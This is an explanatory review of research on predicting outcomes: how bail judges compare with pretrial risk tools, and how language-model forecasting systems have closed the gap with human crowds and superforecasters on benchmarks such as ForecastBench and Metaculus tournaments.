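The way researchers measure an outcome can also limit how well it can be predicted. Suppose a man is certain to commit a crime within a year, but the police arrest only half of the people who do. The best forecast of his arrest is 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, even though his crime was certain. Every study of reoffending that relies on arrests has some of this error, and knowing more about the defendant cannot remove it.

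Sara McLanahan, who had led the Fragile Families study since the 1990s, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables. Salganik doubted that another 13,000 variables would improve the predictions much, since going from four to 13,000 had improved them so little. He was less sure about adding more families, and said "who knows?" about having a million times as many.

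The objection is strong against any claim that prediction of reoffending has reached its limit, because nobody has tested much richer records in these competitions. The competitions still give some evidence that better methods have reached a plateau on the usual files, since dozens of teams using different methods finished close together, even with 18,000 people to learn from. Courts that buy a risk tool today mostly have files like these. A court that wants much better predictions will probably have to collect better information, and the gain may still be small.

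The limit on how accurately world events can be predicted is even less certain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* that nobody knows this limit, but they still made a language model more accurate by training it on questions drawn from past news.

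## 2019 to 2026: judges who are given an algorithm's advice

When a court uses a risk tool, the tool gives the judge a score or a recommendation, and the judge decides whether to follow it. This raises the questions of whether a good tool beats every judge or only the average one, and whether a judge with a tool does better than either alone.

In principle, judges and algorithms should complement each other. Ludwig and Mullainathan write that an algorithm has data on far more cases than a judge does, while the judge knows things about the defendant that no database contains. The judge should depart from the algorithm's advice only when those extra facts matter, as in Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg. Ludwig and Mullainathan call deciding when to do so the override problem.

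### Scoring a judge's overrides

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges' decisions to override a pretrial risk tool in a large mid-Atlantic city, which was among the first places in the United States to adopt one. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for being arrested again. It recommends detention when the arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16% of cases, and otherwise recommends release, with or without regular check-ins.

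Local law requires these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They usually decide from a written report before the hearing. The defendant appears by video, and the hearing generally lasts less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges knew, including details the tool doesn't use, such as the exact charges, the defendant's address and any warning from a pretrial officer.

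The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge who wants to jail fewer people than the tool's designers did will often override it, even while agreeing with its ranking of defendants by risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 85% of defendants, they find the cut-off score at which the tool would also release 85%, then compare the share of released defendants who misbehave under the judge and under the tool. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the tool does will have the same misconduct rate as the tool, however lenient that judge is. If the judge's rate is lower, the overrides helped.

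The tool would release some people whom the judge jailed, though, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. To get around this problem of selective labels, the researchers relied on the fact that chance largely determines which judge a defendant sees. For everyone below a given cut-off score, they calculated the share each judge released and the share of those released who misbehaved. Some judges released nearly everyone in this group, so their results approximate what would happen if the whole group went free. The researchers fitted a straight line through all the judges' results and read off its value at a release rate of 100%.

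The line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the defendants the tool recommended releasing, about 84.5% of the total, and 14.7% for all defendants. Repeating this at other cut-offs produced a curve of the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

For about 90% of the judges, defendants' misconduct rate was higher than it would have been if the tool had released the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, which is about 300 offences a year.

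| Comparison | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|
| The tool | 90% |
| The tool, weighting misconduct by its cost to society | 91% |
| A boosted-tree model using the same facts as the tool | 95% |
| Choosing whom to release at random | 69% |

The result depends on the straight line. Without the line, or any other method based on the chance assignment of judges, the records are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. A more cautious version extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone else. It still put the share at 87% or more.

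The comparison with random choice is less certain. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, and 132 of those (15.9%) misbehaved. The line implies that 147 would have misbehaved if judges had released everyone. By that estimate, jailing the other 170 prevented only 15 cases of misconduct, so the people in jail were less risky than the people released. But the estimate has a standard error of 10. If the true number were 165, the judges would have chosen slightly better than chance.

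The tool was also only modestly better than random choice. At a release rate of 84.5%, its misconduct rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than random choice would give. The boosted trees lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points on average. As in New York, a much more flexible method added little to a simple one that used the same facts.

The 90% is far higher than the 20% or more of New York's busiest judges whom Rambachan's test flagged, but that test clears any judge whose decisions could fit some set of goals. Angelova and colleagues assume they know the judges' goal, which makes their test much more sensitive but open to the objection that a judge was pursuing something else. The assumption is reasonable in this city because the law allows only one goal. The results were similar when missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime were each analyzed separately.

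### The judges who beat the tool

The other 10% of judges had less defendant misconduct than the tool would have had. That is about six judges, with a standard error of six percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

Differences in skill between judges are easier to establish. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and checked whether results in one half predicted results in the other. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, the noise-adjusted correlation was 0.64. Luck would not carry over, so some judges are consistently better than others, though this doesn't prove that the best of them are better than the tool.

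To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues divided all 62 into two groups. The better group included any judge with more than a one in ten estimated chance of beating the tool, which is a generous threshold. That group averaged 1.5 points less misconduct than the tool, and the other group averaged 3.5 points more. If these averages combine to the overall 2.4 points more, the better group heard roughly a fifth of the cases.

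Years of experience did not predict which group a judge was in, and neither did gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree or a past job as a prosecutor. Police work was the only background that did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Bail judges get hardly any good feedback, so it is not surprising that experience made no difference.

The two groups also treated the recorded facts in nearly the same way. They overrode the tool about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for similar defendants. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group using only the facts available to the tool, and the two models had almost identical misconduct rates, slightly above the tool's. The better judges did better than their model, while the other judges did worse than theirs. In terms of the 1960s lens model, the better judges noticed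 enough real patterns outside the formula (a high *C*) to outweigh their inconsistency.

So the difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the tool ignored. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is very useful for predicting risk. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning noted by the pretrial officer, and both do predict misconduct.

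The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After the police arrested a defendant on pretrial release for a homicide or another violent felony, these judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though the defendants they saw had nothing to do with that crime. The better judges' release rate barely moved. Across all judges, the extra detentions were mainly of people the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct did not fall noticeably.

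In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug use and how much money the defendant had.

This is the best available evidence of how well the best judges make bail decisions, but it is a limited measure of human skill because all the judges saw the tool's score. Their release rates fell by about 14 percentage points where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detention. Nobody knows whether the best judges, who beat the tool with its help, would also beat it unaided.

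The better judges may have prevented misconduct as well as predicted it. They were 9.9 percentage points less likely to demand money, 9.3 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision reduces misconduct, judges who order more of it will have lower misconduct rates even if they are no better at predicting who is dangerous.

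### What changed when courts adopted risk tools

Algorithmic advice has had small or short-lived effects on judges' decisions, although it should improve them if most judges are worse than a good tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite research by Megan Stevenson in which judges' decisions returned to their old patterns within a few years of a tool's introduction.

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk people out of prison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, summarises a study of the tool by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. Judges often overrode the tool, and its influence shrank over time. They were more lenient than it recommended towards some groups, defined by age, marital status and employment, and harsher towards Black defendants. Some of the leniency may have been mercy rather than misjudged risk.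 If judges had always followed the tool's advice, there would have been fewer and shorter prison sentences and slightly more reoffending. The reoffending estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges correctly saw some of them as more dangerous.

Advice can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

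The most optimistic figures come from Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies. Risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). These ratios would correspond to a fall in incarceration from 50% to about 39% of defendants, and in reoffending from 30% to about 27%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and a court that adopts a risk tool may change other policies at the same time.

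### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could rule out such coincidences because they ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, a promise to return, with no deposit. The researchers randomly chose whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses nine facts about age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond.

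The interim data cover 1,891 cases. Decisions matched the recommendation 70% of the time when judges did not see it and 75.5% of the time when they did. Seeing it did not change the judges' error rate.

An error here means either a missed risk (a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves) or needless bail (cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it). Needless bail can't be seen in any single case, but the trial can still show whether advice makes it more or less common.

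Suppose there are 1,000 hearings with advice and 1,000 without. Judges without advice give 750 signature bonds, and 150 of these people misbehave. Judges with advice give 760, and 155 misbehave. The advice has added five missed risks, but it has also put five more well-behaved people on signature bonds, 605 instead of 600. Because the hearings are assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave, so five fewer of them must have received needless bail in the group with advice. The total number of errors is unchanged, although nobody knows how many needless bails there were in either group.

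The trial had little chance of detecting a small benefit. The advice raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. If it had changed 56 decisions in every 1,000, and 60% of those changes had been improvements, the error rate would have fallen by about one point. With around 945 cases in each group, differences of two points can easily arise by chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have done if it had decided the cases alone, which no court had tried. The tool and the judges disagreed in 516 cases. In 357 of these, the tool recommended cash bail but the judge accepted a signature bond, so the records show how those people behaved. Only the other 159 cases required best-case and worst-case assumptions. The PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have imposed more needless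 bail. A large language model also did worse than the judges, but a test from 2024 is a poor guide to later models.

### Why the tool lost in Wisconsin and won elsewhere

This finding may not contradict Angelova and colleagues or the New York bail study, where algorithms clearly beat judges, because Ben-Michael and colleagues compared decisions at different levels of harshness. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges without its advice imposed it in 25%. A tool that ranks people better than a judge does can still make more errors than the judge if it is harsher. An invented example of 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom would misbehave on a signature bond, shows how.

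| | Judge | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 250 | 365 |
| Of these, would have misbehaved | 100 (40%) | 153 (42%) |
| Needless bail | 150 | 212 |
| Missed risks | 200 | 147 |
| Total errors | 350 | 359 |
| Total if a missed risk counts double | 550 | 506 |

The tool identifies risky people more accurately, even though it has to go further down its list, but it makes more errors. It does better overall if a missed risk is considered at least twice as bad as needless bail.

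Let *ℓ* be the harm of needless bail relative to the harm of a missed risk. For someone with a risk of *p*, cash bail has an expected harm of *ℓ*(1 − *p*) and a signature bond has an expected harm of *p*, so cash bail is better only if *p* is above *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which few defendants exceed. If needless bail is a quarter as bad as a missed risk, the threshold is 20%. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method lets the reader vary *ℓ* for this reason. Angelova and colleagues avoid the issue by holding the release rate fixed.

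The tools also differed. The PSA is a short checklist, while the New York model used many more facts and was trained on local cases. The choices being judged differed too, because cash bail is not the same as jail. Some people in Dane County paid and went home, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority had asked the jail to hold them. The Wisconsin judges may also have been better than those in New York.

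The difference in harshness fits the result best of these explanations, because most of the PSA's extra errors were cases of needless bail. The trial is therefore strong evidence against letting this tool decide with these thresholds, but much weaker evidence that the judges are better at ranking people by risk than the tool is.

### Who should have the last word

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has so far had, at most, modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They summarise similar laboratory results. In one 2019 experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

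The same pattern appears in other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. In a 2023 study of radiologists, an algorithm's predictions did not improve accuracy on average unless the doctors also received background information about the patient.

If people use advice badly on average, a court could instead try dividing the decisions between judges and an algorithm. Rambachan simulated this on the New York records, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Letting the algorithm decide only where judges made systematic mistakes was better than leaving every decision to judges. Whether it was better to let the algorithm decide everything depended on how the court weighed its goals.

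A court might also let only its best judges override the tool, but it would struggle to identify them. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study had heard about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers still considered most individual estimates too imprecise to rate a particular judge reliably. They suggest giving judges regular feedback on which released defendants later misbehaved, so that they can learn which of the extra facts matter. They also suggest adding to the tool the facts that the better judges use, which could reduce or remove those judges' advantage.

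## 2022 to 2025: language models start below human forecasters and climb

Forecasters of world events are easier to compare than judges are. On forecasting websites and in tournaments, many people state a probability for the same event, such as a strike or a ceasefire, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting because people weigh whatever evidence they can find instead of extrapolating from a statistical series.

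In the early 2010s, US intelligence agencies sponsored a series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. At the end of each year, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) put the most accurate participants together in teams. Anyone who had merely been lucky should have slipped back towards the average the following year, but these superforecasters kept their lead two years running. They were about as accurate 300 days before an event as ordinary forecasters were 60 days before it.

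The superforecasters show real differences in skill over a period of months, though they don't refute Kahneman and Klein's pessimism about long-term political forecasts. Tournaments may help people develop that skill because they give forecasters clear scores, which an analyst's job usually lacks.

### GPT-4 against a tournament crowd

Early language models did badly on tournament questions. In a 2022 test on Autocast, a collection of past questions from forecasting sites, the model got 65.4% of the answers right, compared with 92.8% for the human crowd, according to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A competition with a large prize pool failed to produce a system that came close to the crowd.

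Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in a three-month tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus that attracted 843 people. They compared GPT-4's forecasts with the crowd's median forecast on 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an Indian spacecraft would land a rover on the moon. GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, worse than the crowd's 0.07, and the crowd was closer to the truth on 18 questions.

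GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But with so few questions, it would have needed about 0.17 for a significant difference, so the result doesn't establish that GPT-4 was only guessing. The crowd's forecasts were much better than GPT-4's.

### How a forecasting system works

A language model working alone has little or no information about events after its training data ends, which puts it at a disadvantage in forecasting. Halawi and colleagues built a seven-step system around GPT-4 that looks up recent news and combines several forecasts.

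1. A language model turns the question into search queries. It also splits the question into smaller ones, so a question about an election leads to searches on campaign finances and the economy as well as on polls.
2. The system sends the queries to news services and collects articles published up to the day of the forecast.
3. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low-rated ones.
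4. The cheaper model summarises the remaining articles, and the system passes on the 15 most relevant summaries.
5. GPT-4 reasons in writing before it gives a number. Its instructions tell it to restate the question, argue for both outcomes, weigh the arguments and make a first estimate, then check that estimate for overconfidence and compare it with historical base rates.
6. The system collects six forecasts, three from GPT-4 with different instructions and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further.
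7. It pools the six with a trimmed mean, which reduces the influence of extreme forecasts.

A system can also recalibrate the pooled forecast. If events it rated at 70% have happened 80% of the time, it can report 80% instead. Halawi and colleagues tried the standard recalibration methods and found no improvement, because the pooled forecasts were already nearly as well calibrated as the crowd's.

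To train the modified version of GPT-4, the researchers generated 73,632 forecasts, each with written reasoning, on older questions with known outcomes. They kept the 13,253 that were more accurate than the crowd's forecast but within 15 percentage points of it, and trained on the 6,000 most recent. Without the 15-point limit, the training data could include many bold forecasts that beat the crowd by luck, and the model would learn to be overconfident.

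They tested the system on 914 questions that five forecasting sites had published from June 2023 onwards.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Best model alone | 0.208 |
| System without search or extra training | 0.206 |
| System with search but no extra training | 0.186 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

Search accounted for about two-thirds of the full system's gain over the best model alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a later system, also describes search as arguably the most important component. In the Georgia reoffending competition, by contrast, neither new methods nor the available extra data clearly helped much. A news search can give a model highly relevant facts it lacked, whereas every method has much the same file on a parolee.

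Halawi and colleagues' system was right about 71.5% of the time and the crowd about 77.0%, a gap of 5.5 points, down from 27 on Autocast. Most of the narrowing came from harder questions, which lowered the crowd's accuracy by almost 16 points. The machine's accuracy rose by 6 points despite the harder questions, which is impressive, but the smaller gap exaggerates that improvement.

The abstract also claims that the system beat the crowd "in some settings." One was the set of questions on which the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, where the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. Both scores are only slightly better than the score for always saying 50%. When the crowd was confident, it did much better than the system. The system rarely gave very low probabilities, perhaps because safety training had made the model hedge. It had some information or insight that the crowd lacked,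 since an average of four parts crowd and one part system improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146.

### Twelve models against 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, tested whether pooling different models could replace an elaborate system. They put 31 questions from another Metaculus tournament to twelve models, three of which had internet access, within 48 hours of each question's opening. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the answers. Their pooled forecast scored 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median forecast of a crowd drawn from 925 people.

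The difference was far from statistically significant, but 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds are equally good. The researchers also tested for equivalence, counting the crowds as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 0.081, a margin they acknowledge is wide. For comparison, a larger study later that year found a gap of only 0.025 between superforecasters and the general public.

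Pooling doesn't seem to have helped. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the twelve models together, although this difference could also be chance. The models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events happened, and averaging can't remove an error that most of the forecasters share. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cautions that even among people, a simple pooled forecast is often only modestly better than that of a randomly chosen forecaster.

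Schoenegger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 the human median and asked each for a new forecast. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14. Judges who see a risk score often do worse than a fixed rule would, and the models had a milder version of the same problem.

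### How the future leaks into tests on past questions

Schoenegger's two tests asked about real future events but used too few questions. Halawi and colleagues used 914 questions about past events. This method, called backtesting, saves researchers from waiting months for outcomes. They limit the system to information from before a chosen date, then ask about events whose outcomes they already know. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that information about the future can still leak in.

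A test that includes only questions with known answers can reveal those answers. Suppose a 2025 test includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" before 2026, so a model that knows the test is from 2025 can infer that the answer is "no." Likewise, if the answer to whether a civil war will start before 2036 is already known, it must be "yes." Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' questions and at least 10% of those in another benchmark.

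The flaw is probably too rare to explain Halawi and colleagues' result. Even if their system had scored a perfect 0 on 3.8% of the questions, its average on the rest would have been about 0.186, compared with 0.179 overall. But 3.8% is a minimum, and other kinds of leakage could add to it.

Questions that researchers write from old news stories can give away their answers. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless one had. In the benchmark that contains this question, even weak classifiers could use such clues to get more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right.

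Search engines also leak information from after the forecast date. Web pages change without getting a new date, so a search limited to January to September 2024 returned a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Later events can also affect which old pages rank highest. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

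A model may also have information from after its stated training cutoff. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, normally responded as if its training data ended in October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They can't be sure this was leakage, because people were already discussing a possible visit in October and the date could have been a guess.

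Asking about events that have not happened yet removes all these problems, but a model can still copy human forecasts it finds online, and a forecaster can still gamble. If a tossup election will affect many other questions, someone who answers as if one candidate is certain to win has about an even chance of an excellent score, and may top a leaderboard ahead of someone who honestly says 50%.

### ForecastBench and its human benchmark

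Karger, Chen and colleagues, including Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute, set up a large, live test in *ForecastBench* (2024). The institute runs the test and publishes a new set of questions every two weeks, originally 1,000 and later 500, whose answers are not yet known.

Half of the questions are market questions, taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the month's figure. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of several dates, from a week to ten years ahead. A forecaster's overall score is the average of the market and dataset scores.

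In mid-2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer 200 of the questions. Each member of the public had an hour to answer 20 questions. The superforecasters had nine days, and halfway through they could read and discuss each other's forecasts. Each group's score is based on its median forecast for each question, taken from about 49 members of the public or 8 superforecasters.

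| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown current values and market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was the best of the 17 models overall. It tied with the public only because the researchers gave it the market's forecast. On dataset questions, it outperformed the public without that information. The market scores call for some caution because, for markets that were still open, Karger and colleagues measured how close each forecast was to the latest price.

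Giving the models news articles did not improve their scores, although the articles came from the same search system that had helped Halawi and colleagues so much. This may be because the best models already had the latest market price or statistic, which may reflect most of what the news would have added.

The models did especially badly on questions about two events at once, such as whether the stock market will reach a record high while the economy enters a recession. On a set that included such pairs, GPT-4o, the best model, scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076. The superforecasters had forecast each event separately, and the researchers multiplied those forecasts as if the events were unrelated, which probably understates how well the superforecasters would have done on the pairs.

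Among the 17 models, those with greater general ability, measured by how often users preferred their answers on a public comparison site, tended to forecast better. The correlation between general ability and Brier score was −0.68, negative because lower Brier scores are better. So newer models could be expected to forecast better even without special training in forecasting.

### Why the superforecasters' score changed without new forecasts

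The superforecasters scored 0.096 in the 2024 paper and 0.081 in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. They had made no new forecasts in between, and the main change was in the scoring.

Each round of ForecastBench has new questions, so raw Brier scores from different rounds are not comparable. Bastani and colleagues therefore introduced a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Suppose a market gives an event a 90% chance and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.01, so the question was easy. A forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market. On another question, the market gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, for an error of 0.36. A forecaster who said 60% has an error of 0.16, 0.20 better than the market. The second forecaster gets the better adjusted score despite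 having the larger raw error.

*The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published code, explains how the benchmark converts these differences into scores that resemble Brier scores. Across 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters' error was on average 0.017 lower than the market's. The code adds a constant of about 0.077 to that difference (−0.017), which gives the superforecasters a market score of 0.060.

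Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty. It fits one number for each forecaster and one for each question, so that the two add up as closely as possible to the forecaster's score on that question.

The two editions also cover different outcomes because more questions had been settled by 2025. Bastani and colleagues don't say how much of the fall from 0.096 to 0.081 came from each change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* has since given the figure as 0.086. These scores are meaningful only when compared with others from the same edition.

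### October 2025: past the public, behind the superforecasters

In Bastani and colleagues' update, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, still behind the superforecasters' 0.081. GPT-4, released almost two years earlier, scored 0.131. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Bastani and colleagues warn that the last part of the gap could be the hardest to close.

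The general public had fallen from second place to 22nd. The 20 entries that overtook it may include the same model more than once, with different instructions or information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four of the top ten places in the 2024 table. Still, no model had a better overall score than the public in 2024, and several did a year later.

To show how close GPT-4.5 was to the superforecasters, Bastani and colleagues measured how far each had moved from the score for always saying 50% (0.25) toward a perfect score (0). The superforecasters had covered 68% of that distance and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. But the best achievable score is probably well short of perfect. If it were 0.06, for example, they would have covered 89% and 78%, and the gap would look larger.

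This comparison may understate the models' forecasting ability, because the superforecasters' score comes from a group median while GPT-4.5 gave a single forecast. The models also worked from basic instructions, with no access to news. But the comparison may overstate their ability in another way, because GPT-4.5's market forecasts were mostly copies of the prices it had been shown.

GPT-4.5 also never answered the superforecasters' questions. The comparison relies on other models that answered both older and newer questions. If an older model was 0.03 worse than the superforecasters in 2024, and GPT-4.5 was 0.01 better than that model in 2025, GPT-4.5 would be about 0.02 behind the superforecasters. This assumes that the older model forecast equally well in both years. If its knowledge had become outdated, GPT-4.5 would look closer to the superforecasters than it was. Good Judgment's *What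 ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also points out that the comparison is extrapolated, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in their reputation.

### Metaculus: bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus avoided this problem by having people and machines answer the same questions at around the same time. From the third quarter of 2024, it ran tournaments for forecasting bots and hired professional forecasters with strong records to answer some of the questions. In early 2025, according to Wilson and Bash of Metaculus, 34 bot makers competed for $30,000 on 424 questions, and ten professionals answered 100 of them.

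Metaculus pooled the ten best bots into a team and compared it with the team of professionals. A score of 0 means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The score is roughly 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. If the professionals gave 60% to something that happened and the bots gave 49%, the bots would score about −20.

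| Quarter | Bots' score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The bots' deficit grew from 11.3 to 20.0 points over a period when ForecastBench showed models improving. Metaculus saw no clear trend in these figures, which is reasonable because the intervals overlap so much. The questions also changed, from only yes-or-no questions in the first two quarters to a mix that included numeric and multiple-choice questions from 2025.

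The human benchmarks differ too. ForecastBench compares each new model with forecasts that people made in 2024, while Metaculus compares bots with professionals who make new forecasts every quarter and can improve, perhaps by using language models. To close the gap, a bot has to improve faster than the professionals do.

The bots were also less consistent. If an event can happen in only two ways, which can't both occur, the probabilities of the two ways should add up to the probability of the event. In the third quarter of 2024, according to Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the professionals' sums were 2% too high on average and the bot team's were 24% too high. The professionals beat all 34 bots that had answered more than half of the questions, and 31 of those differences were statistically significant.

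The flat year on Metaculus did not last. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that about a year later the bots' deficit had shrunk to 1.25 points. The interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero, so the result doesn't show which team was better.

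## 2026: claims that AI has matched the best forecasters

At the start of 2026, superforecasters still held first place on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test on questions with no known answers yet. The institute had opened the test to outside teams in October 2025 and let them use any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that two outside entries had tied for second place, ahead of every model the institute ran itself and 0.017 behind the superforecasters on the difficulty-adjusted Brier score.

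That gap equaled about a year of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.117, and a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. If the trend continued, the best AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027. Bastani and colleagues also projected that AI would match them in June on dataset questions, which software generates from statistics, and in August on market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The overall date can be later than both because the best system may differ between the two kinds of question.

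xAI gave Grok web search, a search of posts on X and a tool for running code, asked it each question eight times and averaged the answers. Cassi, a British start-up, built a pipeline much like Halawi and colleagues' system, but in which another model reviews the reasoning behind the forecasts and gives the final one. On market questions, Cassi's system then compares its forecast with the market price, and a model can revise the forecast if the two differ a lot. This step improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, more than half the size of the remaining gap.

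Most people expected AI to take longer to catch up with the best forecasters. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The same month, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its Pro Forecasters, the professionals it hires as a human benchmark, by mid-2027.

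### A statistical tie in July

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* extended the claim to the overall score. Cassi's newest system, the top AI entry, had a p-value of 0.41 in a test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. All four are above 0.05, the level below which researchers usually call a difference real.

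A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal. The institute noted that the margins of error overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. But the gap was also small in absolute terms. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, a newspaper column in Arabic, Harford reports scores on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and the general public 62.8.

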